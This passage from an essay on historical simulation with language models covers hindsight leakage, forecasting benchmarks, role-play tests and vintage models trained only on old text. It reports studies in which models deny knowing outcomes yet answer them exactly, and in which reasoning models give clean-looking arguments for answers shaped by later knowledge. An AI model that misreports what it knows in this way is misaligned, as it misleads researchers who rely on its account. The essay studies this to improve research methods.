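- **Unrelated events:** Catholic emancipation in 1829, which came before the change, and the outbreak of war between the United States and Mexico in 1846, which had nothing to do with it.
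- **Disputed cases:** the repeal in 1846 of the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on imported grain. The famine was one of the reasons the prime minister gave, but pressure for repeal was older.

A short alternate history will leave out most of these, and an omission is hard to interpret. It is better to ask about each item separately, for example whether the United States and Mexico still go to war in 1846, and to repeat every question with and without the premise. The share of answers that change gives a simple measure:

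selectivity = average change for consequences − average change for unrelated events

If the deaths disappear in 95 of 100 answers and the emigration wave in 85, the first average is 0.90. If the Mexican war disappears in 4 answers and emancipation in none, the second is 0.02, and selectivity is 0.88. A model that rewrites everything might get 0.90 and 0.60, for a selectivity of 0.30. A model that ignores the premise gets about 0 on both averages, so its selectivity is also about 0. Researchers should report both averages, because a selectivity near zero can come from either kind of failure. As a control, they can test a premise that shouldn't change any answer, such as a different winner of the 1845 Oxford–Cambridge boat race.

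Once a model has answered the clear cases correctly, its answers on the disputed ones become informative. If 80 of 100 answers still include the repeal of the Corn Laws, the model treats the repeal as having enough other causes to happen anyway. This is a finding about the model, and a historian may well disagree with the model's view of the repeal.

### Telling a model that it is 2018

A simulated cutoff is broader than a single changed fact because the model has to set aside everything that happened after a given date, including events the prompt doesn't mention.

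Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested this with three sets of questions. The first has 675 factual questions whose answers have changed, such as who is president of the United States. The second has 303 questions about word meanings, including "TikTok", which meant only the sound of a clock before the app existed. The third and subtlest has 689 questions about causally linked events. One tells the model that its knowledge ends in 2018 and asks in what year the Tokyo Olympics take place. The Games took place in 2021 because of the pandemic, but someone in 2018 would have said 2020. To answer 2020, a model has to set aside the 2021 date because it depends on an event after 2018.

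GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B succeeded on average on 82.5% of factual questions, 70.0% of questions about word meanings and 19.2% of questions about causally linked events. Gao and colleagues also tested two models that reason before answering. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over two versions of the instruction.

| Model | Facts | Word meanings | Causally linked events |
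|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84.4 | 66.7 | 71.2 |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 89.3 | 59.3 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.0 | 57.5 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4o | 86.0 | 72.0 | 17.3 |

R1 and V3 were trained from the same base model, so a difference in stored knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap between 71.2% and 13.9%. Both instructions required an answer with no explanation, which left V3 no room to work out what the pandemic had changed, while R1 could do this in its reasoning.

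The rates depend on how the researchers defined success. For facts and linked events, the model chose between two answers, and it succeeded if the instruction made it change its choice. For word meanings, it succeeded if its definition moved even slightly closer to the older meaning. Definitions that shifted at random would pass about half the time, so the 70.0% rate for word meanings is only about 20 points above chance. The answer key also has some errors. It gives "yes" as the up-to-date answer to whether Greenland is part of the European Economic Community, though Greenland left in 1985. A model that knows this would say "no" with or without the instruction, so it would be marked as failing.

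Even so, models that answer at once can usually set aside a fact when the question is about that fact, but usually not when it is about something the fact affected. The second case is more worrying for a historian, because a request for a letter from 1912 doesn't mention the war that came later.

### Forecasts that are too accurate

A model asked to set aside later events can give an answer that fits the earlier date while still using what it knows about those events. Asking for forecasts tests for this better than asking for facts, because a model without later knowledge would often forecast wrongly.

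In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. The outcomes of 201 questions were known before the earliest of the models' reported knowledge cutoffs, so every model could have read them. The outcomes of the other 276 were meant to become known only after the latest cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. If the instruction worked, the models would do about equally well on both groups.

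Li and colleagues graded the forecasts as Lu did, by Brier score, which for a single question is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y the outcome (1 or 0). One question was whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro's forecast was 4%, and there was no ceasefire, so its score was 0.04² = 0.0016, which is nearly perfect. Another question was whether any country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash's forecast was 67%, and no country signed, so its score was 0.67² ≈ 0.45. A single good score proves nothing, since 4% was a sensible forecast for anyone in early 2023, so the evidence has to come from average scores.

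Without the instruction, the models did far better on the earlier questions. The instruction closed 48% of that gap. It worked best for business questions (91%) and worst for politics and geopolitics (33%). Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress. If so, the instruction works least well for the events historians most often ask about.

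They then had the models reason step by step and automatically checked the reasoning for references to anything after the cutoff. About 98% of the reasoning contained no such references, and human annotators agreed with the check on 94% of a small sample. The gap remained, at 0.067 for ordinary models and 0.097 for the three models trained specifically to reason, even though the reasoning of those three contained slightly fewer such references.

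A little arithmetic shows how clean reasoning and a large advantage can go together. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a leaky forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast and the outcome:

p = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × y

Here w is the strength of the leak, from 0 to 1. The leak multiplies the forecast's error by 1 − w, and so multiplies the Brier score by (1 − w)². If the honest forecast is 60% and the event happens, the score is 0.16. A leak of w = 0.5 moves the forecast to 80% and lowers the score to 0.04, which is three-quarters of the improvement a full leak would give. The model can argue for 80% instead of 60% without mentioning anything that happened later.

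Reading a model's reasoning, or its letter from 1912, is therefore a poor way to rule out leakage.

### Were the later questions harder?

The gap could also arise because the events of 2025 were harder to predict than those of 2023. In that case, even a model that used no knowledge of the outcomes would do worse on the 2025 events.

Li and colleagues compared the scores of human forecasters on Metaculus, using only predictions from the first two weeks of each question. People scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones. The paper compares this difference of 0.011 with a gap of 0.13 for the models. The 0.13 seems to be the gap without the instruction, since 52% of it is about 0.07, which matches the gaps reported with the instruction. Even the 0.07 gap is about six times the human difference.

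The human scores don't settle the matter, because those forecasters read the news up to the day they answered, while the models were supposed to answer without using anything after January 2023. From that date, an event in 2025 is harder to predict than one in 2023 because it is further away, so some gap would remain even if a model followed the instruction perfectly.

A comparison on questions from the last three months of 2024 avoids this problem. Li and colleagues give GPT-5.1's cutoff as September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2's as January 2025, so only DeepSeek could have read the outcomes. Given the same questions and instruction, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse, with 0.23 against 0.21, so it isn't the better forecaster in general. Correcting for that difference in ability increases DeepSeek's advantage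 on the late-2024 questions from 0.068 to about 0.09. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the study, although it covers only two models.

DeepSeek might also have done better because its training data included the news of October and November 2024, even if it didn't include the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie show that this happens. They scored five leading models only on questions settled after each model's cutoff, so no outcome could have leaked. Four of the models still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, so training on text from the months just before the cutoff must have helped. Whether the training data included the outcomes or only the news leading up to them hardly matters for Li and colleagues' conclusion, since the instruction ruled out anything learned after January 2023, but it matters to anyone testing whether a model has memorized outcomes.

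Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, because background knowledge should fade gradually while memory of outcomes stops abruptly. To test this, they gave two copies of a model the same extra training, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions and the other's had them removed. The jump at the artificial cutoff was 0.052 for the copy trained with outcomes and 0.012 for the other. Li and colleagues report jumps of about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek, each at the model's own cutoff. Question difficulty is an unlikely explanation for this pattern, because it would have affected both models at the same time.

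When Zhang and Stadie applied their method to other leading models, they found a clear jump only for GPT-5.5 (0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff). For most of the others, they could not have detected a leak smaller than about 0.05 to 0.1. Their method also concentrates on the weeks around a cutoff, when few documents about an outcome exist yet. Li and colleagues' earlier questions had been settled for months or years before most of the cutoffs, so reports had more time to accumulate. A model may therefore leak much more about events long before its cutoff, such as those of 1914, than about events shortly before it.

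The groups in Li and colleagues' study were also imperfectly separated. One of the paper's examples of true ignorance is a question about the ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon, which began in November 2024, before the cutoff the paper lists for the model that answered. Such errors would tend to make the measured gap too small.

### Why reasoning models pass one test and fail the other

Reasoning models gave the answer suited to the date far more often in Gao and colleagues' study, but showed more leakage in Li and colleagues' study. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference.

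Gao and colleagues score the answer a model states, so "2020" for the Tokyo Olympics counts as a success even if the model recalled that the pandemic delayed the Games by a year and then subtracted that year. Knowledge of the later event helps with such a question because it identifies the answer to avoid. Li and colleagues instead score forecasts for accuracy. A question about a ceasefire has no obvious older answer to reconstruct, so a model can be accurate only through skill, luck or later knowledge.

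In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about US economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. Each option combined a value with a statement that the model already knew the outcome or that it didn't. They then repeated the questions, instructing the models to answer as of the end of the previous month.

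| Model | Says it knows, no date | Says it knows, past date | Accuracy, no date | Accuracy, past date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39 | 1 | 76 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 33 | 4 | 43 | 44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 | 0 | 41 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37 | 46 | 44 | 43 |

The figures are percentages, and guessing would be right about 27% of the time. For three of the four models, pretending it was a past date almost eliminated claims to know the outcome but did not change accuracy. When asked to pretend it was December 31, 2020 and predict Intel's share price a month later, GPT-5 said it did not know the outcome but picked $55.51, which was correct to the cent. Forecasting skill can't account for results like this, because with the past date GPT-5 was right 83% of the time on periods its training covered and 39% on later ones.

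This also weakens the precaution of asking a model whether it remembers an event. GPT-5 denied knowing 46% of the facts from the period its training covered, but still got 75% of those right.

Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning teaches reasoning models to construct compliant arguments for answers they already have. Their results are consistent with that, but reasoning models may also remember more outcomes and so have more to suppress. Comparing models that recall equally many outcomes when not told to set them aside would help separate these explanations.

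Researchers are trying remedies other than prompts. *TEMPO* (2026) treats leakage as a problem of how models use knowledge and trains them to rely only on evidence from before a given date. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) measures how much each later fact influenced a forecast and describes a system that admits only claims a separate check has verified. Its results suggest that strict enforcement lowers accuracy most on tasks where the model had depended most on later information, so a drop in accuracy may mean that a remedy is working.

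### Characters who know too much

A letter-writer in 1912 is a character who knows less than the model. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested how well models play such characters, using 480 short scenes like those in a computer game. In one, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A companion then asks what the mechanics said. The model is given the whole scene, including a note of which languages the character speaks, and writes the character's reply.

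Every scene has a twin in which only the hidden fact differs, with another object in another place. Zhang's measure is

net use = share of replies with the scene's own fact − share with the twin's fact

A model that only guesses names the twin's fact as often as the real one, so its net use is about zero. Across 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, net use was 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't understand and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. When Zhang asked the models separately what the character could perceive, most answered correctly. In the scenes where they answered correctly about the language, net use was still 68 points.

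Five of the six commercial models did much better, with net use of at most 9 points. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had a net use of 26 points with the standard description and 3 when it reasoned for longer. Reasoning made little difference for most open-weight models. Current models can therefore follow such a limit, but some do so only with certain forms of prompt. Gemma 4 31B went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene data, and two of the commercial models rose from almost zero to 13 and 21 points when several such details changed at once. A model that keeps later events out of a diary might therefore include them in a letter.

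Asking the model to write the character's line as an author, instead of speaking as the character, lowered net use by only about 6 points. Zhang suggests that fiction may be partly responsible, since novels often tell the reader things the characters miss.

Withholding the fact worked reliably. When Zhang replaced each hidden event with what the character could observe, such as someone putting something away, average net use across four kinds of hidden information fell from 61 points to zero. Researchers can apply this to the parts of a historical prompt that they control. "Write a letter from spring 1912, two years before the war" reveals that war is coming, and so does a background note that calls the period "pre-war". Researchers can't withhold what a model learned in training unless they use one that wasn't trained on later text.

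Zhang's twins could still be useful for period-style text. A researcher could add an invented later event to the prompt, such as an earthquake that destroys Trieste in 1913, and replace it in the twin prompt with a fire that destroys Odessa. Both prompts would then request a letter from 1912 by someone who knows nothing of the event. If worry about Trieste appears more often in the first group of letters than in the second, the model is failing to set aside the later event, because neither the fears of 1912 nor the habits of novelists can explain the choice of city. The test would only measure leakage from the prompt, but if a model can't keep an invented earthquake out of a letter, there is little reason to trust it to set aside the First World War.

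## Comparing with models trained on different text

A developer can keep knowledge of the First World War out of a model by training it only on text from before the war. An instruction can't remove that knowledge once the model has learned it. A model trained with such a cutoff, called a vintage model, lets researchers test for hindsight without relying on a prompt. Evans's *Vintage Large Language Models* considers cutoffs from 2019 back to AD 200.

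Suppose an assistant model writes letters set in 1912 that predict a great war, and a model whose training text ends in 1913 predicts one about as often and for similar reasons. Writing from the time was then enough to produce such predictions, so hindsight isn't needed to explain them. The assistant may still have used hindsight, but its letters aren't evidence that it did.

The opposite result, where the vintage model rarely predicts war, is harder to interpret. The model may lack later knowledge, but it may also be smaller, write worse letters, or have learned from different kinds of books. Most of the work in such a comparison is ruling out these other differences. A human expert can't replace the vintage model because, as Göttlich and colleagues point out, a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement cannot "un-know" the war that followed.

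### Talkie and its modern twin

When Levine and colleagues released Talkie-1930 in April 2026, it was the largest vintage model they knew of. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published by the end of 1930, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because works published by then had entered the public domain in the United States.

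Talkie has a twin with the same architecture, trained on modern web pages using the same amount of computation. Differences between the two models therefore can't come from size or design. On average, Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, though the two were similar on basic language understanding and numeracy. On knowledge tests, removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

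The other half of the gap remained on questions that didn't require knowledge from after the cutoff. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and a different mix of subjects explain it. Web pages differ from old books and law reports in genre and print quality as well as in date. So if the twin is used as a control and mentions something that Talkie leaves out, later knowledge is only one of several possible reasons.

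The wording of the request can add to the gap. Luo and colleagues tested this with their own vintage model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text printed up to 1913. They used HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene. On scenes that needed no modern knowledge, the modern model Qwen3-4B scored 66.2% and TypewriterLM scored 36.2%. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite about 2,000 of the scenes in older prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". Qwen's score fell to 54.0% and TypewriterLM's rose to 40.0%, which cut the gap from 30 points to 14. Sending both models the same request in modern English therefore puts the vintage model at a disadvantage, so researchers should also try period wording.

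### Surprise in bits per byte

Researchers can check whether a cutoff had any effect by measuring how improbable a model finds descriptions of dated events. The usual unit is bits per byte:

surprise = −log₂ p(text) / number of bytes in the text

Computers store text in bytes, and most English characters take up one byte each. If a description is 80 bytes long and a model gives it a probability of 2⁻⁹⁶, the surprise is 96/80 = 1.2 bits per byte. At 1.5 bits per byte, the same description would have a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, about 17 million times lower. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens lets us compare models that split text into tokens differently, which we couldn't easily do with the perplexity scores for Victorian prose.

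Levine and colleagues measured Talkie's surprisal (how improbable the model rates a text) on nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and averaged the results by decade. Surprisal increased for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

A working cutoff should produce this pattern, but the descriptions come from modern journalism. Talkie may assign a low probability to a sentence about a moon landing because of a word like "astronaut", whether or not anyone in 1930 could have foreseen the event. So the curve doesn't directly measure how well the model predicts the future.

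Comparing with a modern model helps to rule out another explanation, that descriptions of recent events are harder for any model to predict. Luo and colleagues scored several models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700–2025. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte on events before its cutoff and 1.60 on those after it, and Talkie averaged 1.14 and 1.61. The scores of Meta's Llama 3.1 stayed fairly flat across the centuries and declined slightly for recent events. But Llama also learned modern vocabulary, so this comparison can't show whether the other two models scored worse because of new words or new events.

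### What the curve measures

The clearest evidence on this comes from classical Chinese. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a model of about a billion parameters on 12,262 books selected as written before 1840. The test material was the annals in a history of the Qing dynasty compiled in 1914–27, which cover 1645–1911 in chronological order. Because one work covers years before and after the cutoff, genre and vocabulary change much less than they do between a text about a battle of 1815 and one about a moon landing.

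Liu divided the model's surprise by that of a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B. The ratio was 0.96 for events up to 1820 and 1.33 for events after 1840, a rise of 38%. For other modern models, the ratio changed by no more than about 1%.

However, the ratio began rising before the model's cutoff. It was already 1.04 in the 1820s and 1.10 in the 1830s, up from a low of 0.88 in the 1770s. The court chronicles that make up most of the model's Qing material end in 1820, because officials did not compile the next reign's chronicles until 1856. The model therefore has little detail about the 1820s and 1830s.

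To test this explanation, Liu trained two smaller models on the same text, but gave one 2.7% more, made up of later court records and 113 later books. For every decade up to the 1810s, the two models' surprise differed by at most 2%. In the 1820s, where the added records begin, the model without them had 7% higher surprise, and from the 1840s on its surprise was 10% to 20% higher. Random variation in training is unlikely to explain this, since two runs of the model without the records differed by at most 3% in any decade.

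This pair is a much better control than Talkie and its twin, because almost all the training text is the same. The comparison shows that the curve measures which sources a model has learned from about a given year. Liu also found a curve of similar shape for a model with no known cutoff, so the shape alone isn't enough to date a model.

The same thing could affect the 1912 letter. Luo and colleagues select books by printing year, so their corpus leaves out diaries and letters written in 1912 but first printed in the 1920s. If private fears of war were stronger than public ones, TypewriterLM would understate them, and an assistant trained on those diaries would seem to have more hindsight than it does.

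### How later text gets in

A vintage model is a good control only if its training text stops at the cutoff. Levine and colleagues report that later text often gets in because a modern document has the wrong date or an old book has a recent introduction or footnotes. They filtered Talkie's training text with a classifier that looks for word sequences from later periods, but it missed some later text.

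An earlier version of Talkie with 7 billion parameters had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. When asked who was president in 1936, it named Roosevelt and listed laws he had signed, but dated the Emergency Banking Act to 1935 instead of 1933. Such mistakes can make leaked knowledge look like a guess. The 13-billion-parameter version has also learned some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Talkie's text on the future of Europe could therefore contain hindsight, even though its makers tried to remove it.

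The leak about Czecho-Slovakia in TypewriterLM came from library catalogues, which may date a whole series by its first volume. Luo and colleagues traced another leak to the same cause. An early version of their model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789. They have not yet found the source of a third leak, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

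Books without publication dates are harder still. Liu first dated each Chinese book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. That rule assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of 502–557. The resulting collection contained only scattered material from after 1644, some of it from the twentieth century. When Liu gave the model the Qing reign names up to the one in use in 1840, its top prediction for the next character was the first character of the following reign name. After Liu redated the books, that character ranked 203rd.

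None of Liu's other tests, including the surprise curve, revealed the problem. Even the repaired collection still contains some leaked text, such as 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in a medical classic. A normal-looking curve is therefore weak evidence against a small leak, so it makes sense to also ask a model specific questions about things it should not know.

Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of scanned books reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription software, which uses language models, makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserted modern facts into the old text. Levine and colleagues kept the older software, so Talkie's training text has more transcription errors but fewer modern facts.

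### A modern judge

Post-training can add modern habits even when the original training text contains no modern writing. Levine and colleagues first used examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias to train Talkie to answer questions. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge Talkie's answers and trained Talkie toward the ones Claude preferred. The last step used conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

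They acknowledge that this inevitably makes Talkie's behavior anachronistic, and the smaller version wrote in listicles afterward. If the assistant version answers a question about war with a balanced list of reasons for and against, the balance may come from Claude rather than from 1930.

Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by requiring every word in their example answers to come from a passage printed before 1913, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and people checked them for later knowledge. This protects the wording of the answers much better than a modern judge does, though a language model still helped choose which examples to keep.

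The safest comparison is between two base models, because post-training in only one of them would add another difference. The prompt should open a document instead of giving an instruction. For example, the researcher could write the date, the place and "My dear brother," and let the model continue.

### Testing for leaks with questions

Luo and colleagues also asked vintage models about 1,744 of their events. Each question described an event without its date and asked the model to explain the event and give its year. Under the strict standard, an answer needed the right year and some correct information that was not in the question. The relaxed standard did not require the right year. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. TimeCapsuleLLM is Grigorian and Yaghoobian's Victorian model, and individual developers built GPT-1900 and Mr. Chatterbox.

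| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, assistant | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.9 |
| Talkie-1930, base | 13 billion | 1930 | 2.9 | 8.8 | 0.3 |
| TypewriterLM, assistant | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900, assistant | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
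| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The low figures in the last column don't rule out a leak, because a model that can hardly recall anything would score low even with one. TimeCapsuleLLM's perfect score is almost no evidence against a leak, since the model also failed on nearly every event before 1875.

The problem is clearest in Talkie, whose assistant version recalled six times as many earlier events as the base version and showed leaked knowledge of later events three times as often. Post-training mainly taught the assistant version how to answer, so most of the leaked knowledge was presumably in the base version too, but the questions didn't bring it out. Even the assistant version recalled only about half of the earlier events, so more probably leaked than the nine or so later events its answers showed some knowledge of.

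The test also covers only events. Luo and colleagues warn that attitudes from after 1913 may have leaked into their model too, and that these are hard to detect. Such attitudes could distort a study of framing more than a leaked fact about Czecho-Slovakia would.

### Choosing a model for the comparison

Talkie is the wrong control for the 1912 letter because its training text runs to 1930 and so includes the First World War and more than a decade of writing about it. It would be suitable for testing forecasts of the Second World War, although one answer is not enough. The Decoder quotes Talkie text that describes a second world war as unlikely, while Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that another user got predictions of world war in 1936 and of the sun having stopped shining by 1999.

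TypewriterLM has a suitable date for the letter, but 97.7% of its training text comes from books in Harvard's library, a collection that leans toward American publications. When it writes as an educated European, it draws mainly on what Americans and Britons printed in English. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918. These models could show whether the same fears appear in the language of people who lived between Germany and Russia.

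Ranke-4B allows a cleaner comparison because it is a family of models. According to *Wieszcz-XIX*, its models have 4 billion parameters, were trained on 80 billion tokens and have cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. A researcher could prompt the 1913 and 1946 models to write the same kind of letter. If 30 of 100 letters from the 1913 model predict war and 90 of 100 from the 1946 model do, the added text is the most likely reason, since the same team built both models at the same size.

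Economists also train models on text that ends at a recent date, so that a model forecasting later share prices can't have learned the outcomes. These models usually perform worse than ordinary ones, but *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Malamud, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models and more training text narrow the gap substantially.

Historical models may improve for the same reason. Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text. They hoped to release a GPT-3-level successor in summer 2026 but do not appear to have done so by early December. For now, historical models are better used for likelihood scoring than for free generation. Underwood and colleagues found that they performed better at scoring, but commercial models write far better answers.

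### Correcting for a weaker writer

If a researcher does compare free text, part of the difference will come from the vintage model's weaker writing. A second letter can show how large that part is. It should concern an event that both models know about, such as the war between France and Prussia that began in 1870. Neither model has to do without hindsight there, so a gap between them must have other causes. With each term standing for the share of letters that predict war, the estimate is

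hindsight effect = (modern, 1912 − vintage, 1912) − (modern, 1869 − vintage, 1869)

Suppose a modern model predicts war in 95 of 100 letters dated 1912, and a vintage model does so in 40 of 100, a gap of 55 points. For letters dated 1869 about France and Prussia, suppose the figures are 85 and 60, a gap of 25 points. Subtracting the second gap from the first gives an estimated hindsight effect of 30 points.

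This assumes that the two models would differ equally in both years if they had the same knowledge, which is only roughly true. The war of 1870 probably fills a larger share of the 1913 model's training text than of the modern model's. That would make the 1913 model more likely to predict the war, which would shrink the second gap and exaggerate the effect of hindsight. Repeating the calculation with several earlier wars would show how much the estimate depends on the choice of war.

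### A corpus without a vantage point

Talkie's lack of a fixed date also affects its answers about politics. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, Breen asked it who the current US president was. One answer named Herbert Hoover, who was in office in 1930. Another named James Buchanan and expected Abraham Lincoln to succeed him, which suggests a date around 1860. Futurism reports that David Duvenaud, one of Talkie's makers, told followers that vintage models are not yet smart enough to work out their own cutoff dates.

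Small changes to a prompt can shift the apparent period of the answer by decades. Breen found that a request for a poem that capitalised "Discoveries" produced rhymes in the style of Tennyson, while a more modern wording produced something closer to the 1920s. Post-training also affects the apparent period. One of the etiquette books that Levine and colleagues used for it dates from 1859, and Breen thinks such books made the assistant sound more late Victorian, although the base version has good knowledge of the 1920s.

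So if a vintage model doesn't mention the risk of war, it may be writing as someone from 1860. A researcher can reduce this problem by putting period details in the prompt, such as the name of the current prime minister, and by asking the model afterwards which year the letter comes from. Letters it places in the wrong decade shouldn't count as evidence about 1912.

*What Do Historical Language Models Model?* describes gaps in surviving archives, which a training cutoff does not fill. Even a generated letter that fits the right decade is therefore not a sample of what people thought. If TypewriterLM and an assistant both predict war, their agreement does not establish whether most Europeans expected one.

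Polay, Farr and Jack raise a related objection in Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026). According to the summary in Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice*, they argue that white, male and elite voices dominate Talkie's training text because its makers used text that was easy to get in digital form. They also criticise the makers for not adding guardrails against bigoted answers. The makers had said that adding guardrails would be putting a thumb on the scale, but the critics reply that the choice of texts had already introduced bias.

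They are right that a choice of texts is not neutral. But guardrails would make Talkie a worse control by replacing some attitudes that were in print with a modern standard. A warning to users would distort the evidence less. Their call to release the training data is easier to accept, because anyone who suspects that an answer contains leaked knowledge could then search for the source, as Luo and colleagues did for their own model.

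### Old bird names

A small amount of fine-tuning can change how a model describes the world, although the comparisons above treat the training text as the main influence. In 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a modern assistant, on 208 examples in which the user asks for a bird species and the assistant gives a name that people used in the nineteenth century but no longer use.

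The fine-tuned model often answered as if it were the nineteenth century, even on subjects unrelated to birds. Its answers gave the number of US states as 38 and listed the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In a similar experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to use the old German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia, and it answered as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. They repeated some of their experiments on open models, so the effect isn't unique to GPT-4.1.

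They explain the result in terms of personas, by which they mean patterns of behavior rather than a single consistent character. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a persona after training is

P(persona | examples) ∝ P(examples | persona) × P(persona)

A nineteenth-century speaker would be far more likely than a modern assistant to give only outdated names. Suppose the chance of an outdated name is 1 in 2 for the nineteenth-century speaker and 1 in 1,000 for the assistant. Each example then multiplies the odds of the older persona by 500, and ten examples multiply them by about 10²⁷, which is enough to make it the more probable persona even if it was very improbable at the start.

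But a third persona, a modern assistant that uses old names only for birds, fits the examples equally well. Whether the model adopts this persona or the nineteenth-century one therefore depends on the starting probability of each, P(persona). Betley and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 had learned from many texts by nineteenth-century speakers and from none by people who sound nineteenth-century only when they talk about birds. They present this as speculation, and they have no general method for predicting what a model will infer from a small set of examples.

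The age of the names may not be the only cause of the nineteenth-century answers. Fine-tuning a model on hundreds of bare bird names is unusual in itself, and the choice of species could also suggest an old book. The right baseline is a copy fine-tuned on modern names in the same format. If that copy also gives some nineteenth-century answers, the researcher should attribute only the difference between the two copies to the old names.

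The fine-tuned model's answers don't all fit one date either. The United States had 38 states from 1876 to 1889, and by then the telegraph had been in use for more than 30 years. The model seems to have picked up a general idea of the nineteenth century, much as Talkie mixes Hoover with Buchanan.

The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 still had everything it learned in its original training to draw on, and 208 short examples are very unlikely to have erased the number of states. It answered "38" because of the role it was playing. Someone who saw only its text could easily conclude that it had learned from old books and knew nothing of the twentieth century. For the same reason, a modern model fine-tuned to write like 1912 can't replace a vintage model as a control. It may have the right style, but it still stores what happened in 1914. *Time Machine Experiments* describes a vintage model as "not merely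 prompted to imitate an earlier period".

A consistent outlook in generated text is therefore weak evidence that the model has a fixed worldview, because a little extra training or a capital letter in the prompt may be enough to change that outlook. Vintage models would allow a direct test. Breen suggests post-training one on the records of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, instead of on etiquette manuals. Researchers could post-train two copies of the same base model, one on each set of texts, and ask both whether a servant may contradict her employer. If their answers differ, the difference must come from post-training, since the base model is the same.

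## Checking that a result survives new samples, new wording and another judge

Suppose a researcher asks a model for 100 short accounts of the Irish famine, and a judge finds that 30 of them blame the British government for the deaths. Someone who repeats the study will probably get a different number. The difference may be due to chance, or to a change in the prompt's wording, the subjects, the model version or the judge, and each of these needs its own check.

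| Source of variation | Check |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | Generate many texts from the same prompt |
| Prompt wording | Write ten or more prompts that mean the same, and generate texts from each |
| Choice of subjects | Choose subjects by a fixed rule, then recalculate the result with some of them missing |
| Model version | Run the same prompts on each version, and again at the end of the study |
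| Judge | Compare its verdicts with human labels, reword its instructions, and try a second judge |

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures three of these separately. For each question, it reports the spread of a model's answers over 10 repeats of one prompt, the spread over 30 wordings at temperature 0, and the spread between the average answers of different models. If rewording changes the answers as much as switching models does, a gap between two models under a single wording is weak evidence that the models differ.

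### How many texts are enough

For a share p among n independent texts, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n )

For 30 texts out of 100, this gives 21% to 39%. The interval covers only the random choice of tokens under that one prompt.

Now suppose the 100 texts came from ten wordings, with ten texts each. Texts from the same wording tend to resemble each other, so each one adds less information than an independent text would. A formula from survey statistics, which Kohli (2026) applies to panels of judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gives the effective sample size:

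n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

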